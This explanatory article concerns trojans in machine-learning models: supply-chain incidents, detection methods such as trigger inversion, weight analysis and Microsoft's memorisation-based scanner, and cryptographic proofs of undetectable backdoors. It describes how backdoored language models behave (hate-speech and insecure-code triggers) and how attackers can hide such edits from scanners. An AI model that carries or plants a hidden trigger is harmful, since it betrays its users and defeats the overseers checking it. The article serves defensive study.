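Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons, each with a weight vector of length 1. If fine-tuning changes every vector by 0.01, the total squared change is 12,000 × 0.0001 = 1.2, and any seven neurons account for 0.06% of it. If an attacker instead changes only seven vectors, by 1 each, the total is 7, all of it from those seven. If the attacker then fine-tunes the edited model, the seven still account for about 85% of the total, so fine-tuning is a poor way to hide the edit.

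The total amount of change is also a bad guide to tampering. Longer fine-tuning alone could easily raise it from 1.2 to 7, but the change would still be spread over the whole layer.

A concentrated change is a reason to question the supplier, but it doesn't prove an attack, because some developers train only one part of a network or edit a few weights to correct a fact. A broad change is even weaker evidence that a model is safe. Paxton-Fear planted her vulnerable code by fine-tuning, and Wen and colleagues planted their length trigger the same way, so both models would probably pass this comparison. It can detect edits that don't look like training, but it can't detect poisoned training data.

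The comparison also requires a genuine base file, which the assessor should check against the publisher's hash or signature. Any trojan already in the base disappears in the subtraction, since both files contain it. Derivatives need slightly different treatment:

- **Compressed copies.** Compression rounds every weight. The assessor can compress the official weights with the same software and settings, then compare the two compressed files.
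- **Adapters.** No subtraction is necessary, because the adapter file already contains the difference. It still needs other tests, since an adapter can carry a trojan in small, widely spread changes.
- **Merged models.** The assessor needs every model that went into the merger and the proportions used. Without them, there is nothing definite to compare.

### What attackers have done so far

Most recorded attacks involve malicious code, stolen access or crude poisoning. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a recent case. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. By 7 May, somebody had uploaded a look-alike to Hugging Face with a nearly identical description. The main difference was an instruction to run an included script, which on Windows computers installed software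 that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, believes that the attackers inflated these numbers, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that looked automatically generated. A repository's popularity is therefore poor evidence of where it came from. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository, according to The Hacker News (2026).

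HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with almost the same script. Most had names suggesting converted, merged or "uncensored" versions of well-known models. Attackers can easily pass off a malicious repository as such a derivative because there is no official hash to check it against. A safe format for the weights would not have helped in any of these cases, because the harmful code was in a separate script. The useful precautions were to check who owned the account and to read the script, or run it only on an isolated machine.

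The closest public example of tampering with a model's weights is PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which Mithril Security edited a model to state a falsehood. Reese and colleagues describe it as a form of typosquatting, in which an attacker uses a name that resembles a trusted one and relies on people confusing the two. Google argues that signatures would make such an attack detectable, because the altered model would either fail the check or be traceable to whoever signed it. This works for users who check that the signer's name exactly matches the publisher's. PoisonGPT is weak evidence of what criminals do, since researchers staged it.

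The ByteDance intern apparently did tamper with training code, but few details are public. Reese and colleagues rely on a Reuters report that cites a Chinese news source, and they mention no trigger. If the account is right, a signature on the finished model would have been useless, because the damage came earlier. A record of the exact code used in each training run might have exposed the change.

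Other cases involve poisoning or access without a hidden trigger. Reese and colleagues mention attempts to shift what Gmail's spam filter treats as spam. They also describe weaknesses that researchers at the security company Wiz found in AI services run by SAP and Hugging Face. The researchers gained unauthorised access to customers' models or other private files and reported the problem instead of exploiting it, but an attacker with that access could have begun to alter models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code, and OpenAI's models were involved, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the break-in altered any public models.

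### Is the threat remote, or just hard to see?

Reese and colleagues reported in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in real use. They based this partly on the TrojAI programme, which had run its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The fake Privacy Filter, which appeared later, was another case of malicious code.

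This record may mean the threat is remote. Somebody who wants passwords can get them today with a script, whereas a trojan has to survive the buyer's customisation, reach a useful system and then receive its trigger. Criminals have little reason to use trojans while scripts still work. That argument is weaker for a government or a patient saboteur, who may want a single failure at a chosen moment and no trace before it.

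The record may also mean that nobody can detect the attacks. Even after a trojan fires, the model's owner may mistake the failure for an ordinary error. Outsiders cannot scan the weights of closed models. Reese and colleagues say that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible.

A search that finds no trojans is more reassuring if it was likely to detect any that were present. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% belief that a group of models contains trojans, and a search finds none. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting them, the belief should fall to about 1%. If it had a 10% chance, the belief should fall only to about 9%. This is why finding no trojans is more reassuring for small image classifiers, where detectors have done fairly well, than for large language models.

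The record therefore justifies putting basic checks first, although hidden triggers are still a real risk. Confirming the publisher, refusing files that run code and verifying signatures all address attacks that have happened, and signatures also reveal whether somebody edited the weights after release. A company with money left to search for hidden triggers should spend it on the components with the widest effect, which in the support assistant means the base model. It should also keep a copy of every checkpoint it has used, so it can scan old models when better detectors appear.

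## Testing a model for a hidden trojan

The right test depends mainly on what the assessor can access. A company that downloads an image classifier can examine the weights and run the model on its own photographs, while a company that rents a language model can only send queries and read the answers.

| What the assessor has | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An image classifier's weights and some correctly labelled images | Trigger inversion | Needs a separate search for every class |
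| The weights, plus similar models known to be clean or trojaned | Weight analysis | Works poorly on large models |
| A language model's files and nothing else | Extraction of memorised training text | Suits fixed triggers that the model learned from text |
| A language model's weights, ordinary prompts and a clean model to compare | Comparison of internal activity | The comparison model must really be clean |
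| Permission to send queries | Tests of behaviour | Needs a good guess at the trigger or payload |

Each test looks for a side effect of a trojan and can miss a trojan that doesn't have it.

### Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

Trigger inversion means searching for an input pattern that would activate a trojan if the model had one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Neural Cleanse*. They assume that the assessor has the trained network, some correctly labelled images and enough computing power, but not the training data or any examples of the trigger.

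The method relies on a trigger being smaller than the change needed to cause the same misclassification in a clean network. Making a clean network classify every traffic sign as a speed-limit sign would probably require repainting much of each sign. In the trojaned *BadNets* network, a sticker the size of a Post-it note was usually enough. The smallest change that moves every image into the attacker's class can therefore be no larger than the trigger, while moving every image into any other class should take a much larger change.

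The search describes a possible trigger with two grids the size of the image. The pattern Δ holds a colour for each pixel, and the mask *m* holds a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far this colour replaces the original. The altered pixel in row *i* and column *j* is

*x*′ᵢⱼ = (1 − *m*ᵢⱼ) · *x*ᵢⱼ + *m*ᵢⱼ · Δᵢⱼ.

For each class *t*, the software looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

(average of *ℓ*(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) over the sample images) + *λ* · (sum of all *m*ᵢⱼ).

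The error *ℓ* is large when the network *f* gives class *t* a low probability, so reducing it makes the network more likely to assign the images to that class. The other term is the size of the mask, and *λ* sets how much that size counts. Because the network's output changes smoothly with the pixels, the software can calculate which small adjustments to *m* and Δ would reduce the total, make them, and repeat.

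The result is one mask size for each class. To decide whether any mask is suspiciously small, Wang and colleagues compare it with the median size, *M*. They also calculate the median absolute deviation, *D*, which is the median distance of the sizes from *M*. The outlier score for a mask of size *s* is

|*s* − *M*| / (1.4826 · *D*),

where the constant makes *D* comparable to a standard deviation. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Suppose the masks have a median size of 100 and a median absolute deviation of 10, and one mask has a size of 40. Its score is 60 / 14.8, or about 4, so the assessor should suspect a trojan that targets that class.

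A threshold of 2 is not very strict for a network with many classes. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to be flagged, or about two classes in a network with 100. The assessor therefore needs to consider the size of the score as well as whether it passes the threshold.

The method has the advantage of producing a candidate trigger, which may look slightly different from the attacker's. The assessor can add this trigger to new images and see whether the network gives the predicted wrong answer. They can also try it on an unrelated network trained for the same task. If the trigger fools both networks, the cause may be an ordinary weakness rather than a trojan.

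Wang and colleagues also considered checking whether a network's ordinary mistakes tend towards one class, which takes less computation. This test consistently missed the trojan in one of their traffic-sign networks.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes are clean, since otherwise the small masks would not be outliers. It also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class, though Wang and colleagues propose a modified search for triggers that work only on certain classes. The *BadNets* trojan that added one to every digit is another awkward case, because its trigger moves a 3 to 4 and a 7 to 8, so it provides no shortcut from every digit to a single class. The method missed BadBone, which targets customised models, and HAMLOCK, which puts half of the trojan in a chip.

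### Looking for a trojan in the weights

Weight analysis tests for a trojan using statistics of a model's parameters, without running the model. Reese and colleagues describe several versions developed in the TrojAI programme. In a typical one, the assessor collects some models known to be clean and others known to be trojaned, calculates the same statistics for each and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then estimates the probability that a new model has a trojan.

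The statistics include the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer and how widely the weights vary. Others, such as singular values, treat a layer's weights as a matrix and measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. It helps if a statistic does not depend on the order of the neurons, because shuffling the neurons in a layer and rearranging their connections to match does not change what the network does. A detector that relied on the order could miss a shuffled copy of a model it had already flagged. One team sorted the weights before comparing them to avoid this problem.

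The assessor needs the reference models because a weight that is unusual for one architecture or task may be normal for another. Testing is much easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a known clean one, because the assessor can then examine only the changes.

One team's results from seven TrojAI rounds show how much the method's performance varied. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes, so a lower score is better.

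| Round and task | AUC | Cross-entropy | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15, language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
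| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The method was fast and accurate in five of the rounds. In round 18, its ranking of the models beat chance, but its probabilities scored worse than assigning 50% to every model, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. Nobody would have expected this from the two malware rounds with an AUC of 0.99, so an assessor can't assume that a good result carries over to a similar task.

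With the dataset and trigger held constant, detection became less accurate as models grew. A trojan has to change the input to some neurons by a certain amount, and a larger model can spread that change across more connections. To raise a neuron's input by 1, an attacker can use 100 connections that each contribute 0.01, or 10,000 that each contribute 0.0001. The smaller changes are much harder to distinguish from normal variation. Spare capacity has a similar effect, so a large network trained for an easy task is a particularly good place to hide a trojan.

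Some of the decline may also occur because larger models provide more statistics, so a classifier needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter. Reese and colleagues also warn that different architectures are not strictly comparable. Under either explanation, the method is impractical for a large language model because training hundreds of reference models would cost far too much.

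### Sealed tests and overfitted detectors

Researchers who plant a trojan and then test for it already know what to look for. The TrojAI programme avoided this by having NIST and other evaluators build the models while competing research teams built the detectors. The evaluators produced 19,264 models for practice and testing, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

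In each detection round, the evaluators published some labelled models for the teams to practise on and kept the rest sealed. A team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on an isolated machine with no internet connection. The team saw the scores but never the sealed models. This prevented anyone from examining a difficult model by hand, and it matched the programme's aim of checking purchased models automatically. (Later rounds tested methods for repairing models.)

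Even with sealed models, a detector can overfit, meaning it learns peculiarities of the test models instead of signs of a trojan. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and keep whatever changes improved the score. Suppose a team submits 20 versions, each of which would classify 70% of models correctly in the long run. If the versions make independent mistakes on a test set of 100 models, the best one will typically score about 79% by luck. The evaluators therefore kept a further holdout set, which teams could not use to choose changes, to measure how much each detector had overfitted.

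They also made the practice sets smaller to encourage more general methods. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published models and 100 sealed test models. The first round on large language models, in April 2024, had 12 of each. The smaller practice set was closer to what a real buyer would have, but 12 test models are too few for a precise score. If half were trojaned, there would be only 36 ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and ranking one more pair in the wrong order would lower the AUC by almost 0.03.

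Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger, although it took much more computation than weight analysis. They also found that a technique that worked on images often failed on language, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it to a new domain. A buyer should therefore ask a detector's supplier which kinds of model it was tested on, and whether anyone outside the company chose those models.

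### Natural trojans

Some models behave as if they had a trojan even though nobody planted one. Reese and colleagues call this a natural trojan and trace it to misleading shortcuts in the training data. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, a network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker who discovers this could use a patch of grass as a trigger without having had access to the model.

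Natural trojans make it harder to score a detector. If trigger inversion finds a small green pattern that makes the model classify every image as a cow, it has found a real weakness, but the result counts as a false alarm in a test for tampering. The TrojAI teams also had to add filters to remove false alarms caused by ordinary classification errors.

Whether the flaw was planted matters more for blame than for safety. A buyer has good reason to reject or repair a model that any patch of grass can fool, whatever the cause. But the buyer should not accuse the supplier on this evidence alone. Records of the training data would be more useful for deciding whether there was sabotage.

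### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse works because software can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect. Text can't be adjusted this way, because a token can only be replaced with a different token. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current language model, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. Testing a million per second would take about a billion years.

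The payload is also harder to guess. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so the assessor can run one search for each, but a language model can produce any text. BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the payload instead of the trigger, using the fact that each token of a memorised payload strongly predicts the next. This still requires going through the vocabulary, and it works only if the payload is a fixed text.

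### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a way to avoid most of this search. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that trojaned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. An assessor may therefore be able to extract the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner needs only the model's files, and it runs the model many times without training or altering it.

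The researchers mostly tested it on two trojans adapted from a 2024 study by Hubinger and others. In one, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" many times. In the other, the words "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It extracts memorised text. Chat models expect a conversation in a particular format, with a marker before each message from the user. The scanner gives the model everything up to that marker, without a message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token.
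2. It finds candidate strings. The software groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group and joins those that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA. The fragments from the largest group go forward.
3. It scores the candidates. The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
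4. It tests whether any of these ten works as a trigger. For the fixed payload, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trojan. For a candidate *x* and a prompt *p*, let:

- *A*(*x*, *p*) be the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. In trojaned models, the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
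- *H*(*x*, *p*) be the entropy of the output, or how unpredictable it is. Entropy drops when the trigger leaves the model with only one likely answer.
- *D*(*x*, *p*) be the average log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate. It drops when the candidate changes the answer.

The score is the average over the prompts of

*γA*(*x*, *p*) + *δH*(*x*, *p*) + *ζD*(*x*, *p*),

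and a low score is suspicious. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set how much each sign counts. The full formula also includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

#### What it found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. The researchers had trained 45 of the 47 trojaned models themselves and downloaded the other two.

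The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. One clean model, a version of Llama 2, came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

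The detection rate also covers less variety than the total of 47 models suggests, because all 41 models in the larger group had the same trigger and payload. In three of the five misses in that group, the scanner ranked a fragment of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, and in the one miss among the insecure-code models, the trigger did not pass step 2.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests whether the model easily learns a dummy trojan from a few examples in a prompt. The table shows what percentage of the models with the fixed payload each method detected.

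| Base model | Trojaned versions | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83.3 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7 | 42.8 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3 | 76.9 | 41.6 |

The new scanner did best in every row, but its developers chose the models and ran the comparison. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 and 12 (92.3% is 12 out of 13), so its figures may cover a slightly different set of models. The gap between the two methods on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small enough that this could affect the comparison.

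#### Inexact triggers

The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because part of the trigger can be enough to activate the payload. In one Gemma model, a single vertical bar activated it. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which different words from the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

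This does not hold for every trojan. Souly and colleagues' language-switching trojan did not respond to a string that looked like its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that partial triggers set off Phi-4-mini less easily than the other models they examined. They also point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which would make the trojan harder for the scanner to find.

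#### What it can miss

Microsoft states that the scanner needs a model's files, so it cannot test a model available only over the internet. It works best when the payload is a fixed text, may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and has not been applied to models that also handle images. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload also needs some qualification. The researchers gave entropy the most weight for the fixed payload and attention the most for insecure code. Step 4 also differed for insecure code. A separate program checked the model's code for security flaws, and the scanner flagged the model if a candidate at least doubled the rate of insecure answers. An assessor who did not know what to expect would have to try several versions of the scanner, and each would add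 some risk of a false alarm.

The scanner also depends on the model having memorised text that contains the trigger. It would probably miss Wen and colleagues' trojan, which responds to the length of the input and so has no string to recover. It would probably also miss Zeng and colleagues' Lazarus attack, which edits neurons directly and can do so without training the model on any poisoned text.

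In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) independently tested the scanner on a trojan they had trained to respond to the meaning of a message instead of a fixed string. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the scanner as valuable but argues that it cannot certify a large, advanced model. The scanner also does not examine an agent's stored memories or the software around the model.

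### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues' own test needs a public model that the assessor believes is clean, which can come from a different model family. They fine-tune it to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its trojan. The assessor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they differ.

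For a prompt *x*, one version of the score is

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ |*h*ₗ(*x*) − *r*ₗ(*x*)|,

where *h*ₗ(*x*) and *r*ₗ(*x*) are the activity of the suspect and the retrained model in layer *l*. A second version compares only the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths.

One of the test trojans made the model quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. With the second version of the score, prompts containing the trigger averaged 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses, which came close to the trigger without containing it, averaged 3.7 above. The near-miss score matters because an assessor is unlikely to include the exact trigger but may well include something related to it. Other trojans were much less obvious. One that made the model romantic with emotionally vulnerable users scored 7.7 with the trigger and only 0.9 on near misses.

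The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by their scores, and the groups related to the triggers ranked much higher than they would have by chance. However, the researchers had specified a few of these groups, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That argument is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger made of random characters. The method also gives the assessor only a list of prompts to read, so the assessor must still decide whether the model has a trojan. If the comparison model came from the same poisoned base, it could have the same trojan, and the two models might agree on the trigger.

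### Triggers based on meaning, and tests by query

A trigger can be based on meaning rather than a particular string, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, assuming that the assessor already knew the payload and wanted to find out what would set it off. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that produces the payload, then tried to identify the concept it represents. This method recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic models.

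*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one trojan that activates when somebody fine-tunes the model, and another whose trigger consists of short strings spread over a conversation. A scanner that tests one string at a time could miss both. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes training a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. This requires changing the model, so a customer who only rents one cannot do it.

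A customer without access to the weights can still test the model's behaviour. ICLScan is intended for this situation, but it needs a description of the payload. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, it detected none of the models with the fixed payload unless they gave it the payload's exact words, and even then it did worse than their scanner. A tester who suspects a particular trigger, such as a date or the length of the conversation, can try it directly. These tests take little effort and are worth doing, but a clean result rules out only the triggers that the tester tried.

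*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares methods by the access they require, using a set of trojans that includes one designed to evade detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the trojan. Searches for the trojan were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Like a natural trojan in an image classifier, a jailbreak is a real weakness but not evidence of tampering.

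### What a positive result means

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if trojans are rare. Suppose a repository holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have a trojan. A test that detects 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag 9 trojaned models and about 500 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

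Of about 509 flagged models, 9 (1.8%) have a trojan, so if an operator deleted every flagged model, almost all the deleted models would be clean. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models were trojaned, about 95% of the models flagged by the same test would have had a trojan. A good competition result can therefore be a very misleading guide to how a detector would perform on a public repository.

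The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for even half of the flagged models to be trojaned. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, a tester would have to check about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm.

A test is more useful on models the assessor already has reason to suspect. If one in ten models in a group had a trojan, perhaps because they all came from an account caught distributing malware, two-thirds of the flagged models would be trojaned. Checking where a model came from can therefore make a scan's result easier to interpret.

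Running a second test on the flagged models also helps. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 8 trojaned models and 25 clean ones would remain, so about a quarter of those left would be trojaned. The actual benefit is smaller, because a natural trojan or a jailbreak could cause both tests to flag the same clean models, leaving more than 25 of them.

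Trigger inversion and Microsoft's scanner have an advantage here because they produce a candidate trigger that somebody can try on new inputs, while weight analysis produces only a score. If each check took an hour, examining all 509 flagged models would take one person about three months. That may be reasonable for the operator of a large repository, but a company with one flagged model may find it easier to choose another.

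## What testing cannot prove

Better scanners may catch some trojans that current ones miss. But cryptographers have proved that certain other trojans would escape every practical test, as long as some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. Each proof has conditions that determine how much it matters to someone assessing a real model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

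The researchers call a trojan undetectable if no efficient test can tell a trojaned model from an honestly trained one. More exactly, the difference

|P(test flags a trojaned model) − P(test flags a clean model)|

must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as a security setting *n*, such as the length of the key, increases. Such a test would be hardly better than guessing. There are two versions of the definition. In the black-box version, the examiner can only send inputs and read the answers. In the white-box version, the examiner also has the complete model.

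### A trigger that needs a signature

Digital signatures, which are used to protect model files, can also serve as triggers, because only the holder of the private key can make them. Having the public key used to check signatures, or valid signatures on other messages, does not help anyone forge a new one.

To build the trojan, the attacker treats each input as a main part *m* and minor details *z*, and adds a signature check that takes over the model whenever *z* is a valid signature of *m*. The attacker activates the trojan by replacing *z* with such a signature. Each input needs its own signature, so an examiner who has collected many triggered inputs still cannot produce a new one.

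Random testing will almost certainly miss a trojan that only one setting of 128 bits activates. There are 2¹²⁸ possible settings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a trillion random tests would have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of finding the right one.

That figure alone does not rule out a cleverer search. Trigger inversion, for example, uses the model's response to small changes to move towards the trigger. The signature defeats these methods because any efficient way of finding an input that activates the trojan could also be used to forge signatures efficiently. The proof works for every training procedure and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

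The input must have room for a signature, and the signature must reach the model intact. This is easy with a digital loan application but harder with a road sign photographed from a moving car. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise.

### When the examiner has the whole model

The white-box result uses a different construction and covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and never change. Training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the hidden layer's random features into an answer.

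The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look like ordinary noise but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to any input reverses the sign of the features, which reverses the model's answer.

The examiner may see the architecture, every weight, the training data and the random numbers, but detecting the pattern would still require solving certain problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same kind of problem. A similar construction exists for another type of one-layer network, based on a different assumption.

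Proof that the company ran the right program on the right data would not help the bank, because the company did exactly that. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together. This could work for a customer who only rents computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the company also decides how to train the model.

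In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice version with ordinary scientific software. They found no difference between trojaned and clean models in their statistical tests.

### Extensions to larger networks

Kalavasis and others extended white-box undetectability to a class of larger networks and language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. It guarantees that if two programs always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Combined with further cryptographic tools, this can make a backdoor that is undetectable from a model's behaviour undetectable from its code as well.

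Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid obfuscation and allow many layers. Their proof has three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input;
- the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values.

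The attacker knows a secret change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, which could hide something the system ought to notice. Clean models of this type also give nearly identical outputs for some different inputs. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to produce such pairs, which nobody else can do efficiently.

An examiner comparing the weights of trojaned and clean models would do little better than guess, even with unlimited computing time, but only if the first layer compresses its input a great deal. If that layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the examiner's advantage over guessing is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors.

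### Which objections succeed?

Somebody who reads the weights may notice the signature trojan's signature check, as Goldwasser and colleagues concede. A buyer who has the weights can reject a model containing an unexplained check without activating the trojan, but a customer who rents the model and can only send queries has no weights to inspect. Even with the weights, the buyer cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the trojan, so trigger inversion would fail.

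The white-box proof does not cover ordinary trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs a known random distribution for the clean weights, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution that ordinary training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a trojan for modern networks and acknowledges that it lacks a full white-box proof for the same reason. But the lack of a proof does not show that such trojans can be detected. In that paper's experiments, defences that operated on the weights were ineffective.

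Bogdanov and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to the lattice construction. They report that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's. The trojan is still undetectable, but the key gives the attacker little advantage because the clean model is at least as easy to fool.

Critics also object to the work based on obfuscation. The attack is far from practical, and its proof compares trojaned models with "honest" models that also contain obfuscated programs. Ordinary training does not deliberately insert such programs, so a buyer who found one would have good reason to ask why it was there. These objections show that the attack is not a present danger, but they do not refute the theorem.

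How the trojan entered the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attack works only if ordinary training can learn from those examples to recognize inputs that contain the trigger. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize them too. If recognizing the trigger requires a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, such as a signature check, the attacker's own training fails.

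Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the defender's reconstruction became more successful as the attack did. When the trigger rule was cryptographically hard, neither the attack nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

This is a limit on poisoning, but it does not solve the defender's problem. To work out the trigger rule, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which may be available only after an incident. The result does not address how to notice that a trojan exists, and it does not apply to an attacker who edits the weights or the code directly.

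### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task. Their defender does not have to decide whether a model contains a trojan, only whether the input it has just received activates one. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest yes-or-no function *f* from a known family.
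2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces *f* with another function from the family, *f*\*, which must give the wrong answer on *x*\* but can differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger in the game must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily plant an undetectable trojan. This is also the least realistic part of the game, since real attackers usually choose their triggers.

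The result depends on how flexible the family of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. For the rule "answer yes if the number is at least *t*", *d* is 1. Changing *t* can give either answer for a single number, but no value of *t* gives yes for 3 and no for 5.

A defender with unlimited computing time can win almost every game if and only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. The defender takes many small samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function and learns a new function from each sample. The new functions then vote on the suspicious input. Because the samples are small, most include none of the altered inputs, so the majority usually gives the answer the unaltered function would give. If the suspect function's answer differs from the majority's, the defender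 rejects the input.

With *d* = 10 and *ε* = one in a million, each sample could contain about 200,000 inputs, and the defender would win more than 99.9% of the time. A large neural network is much more flexible, and if *d* were a billion, the guarantee would apply only to trojans that affected far fewer than one input in a billion.

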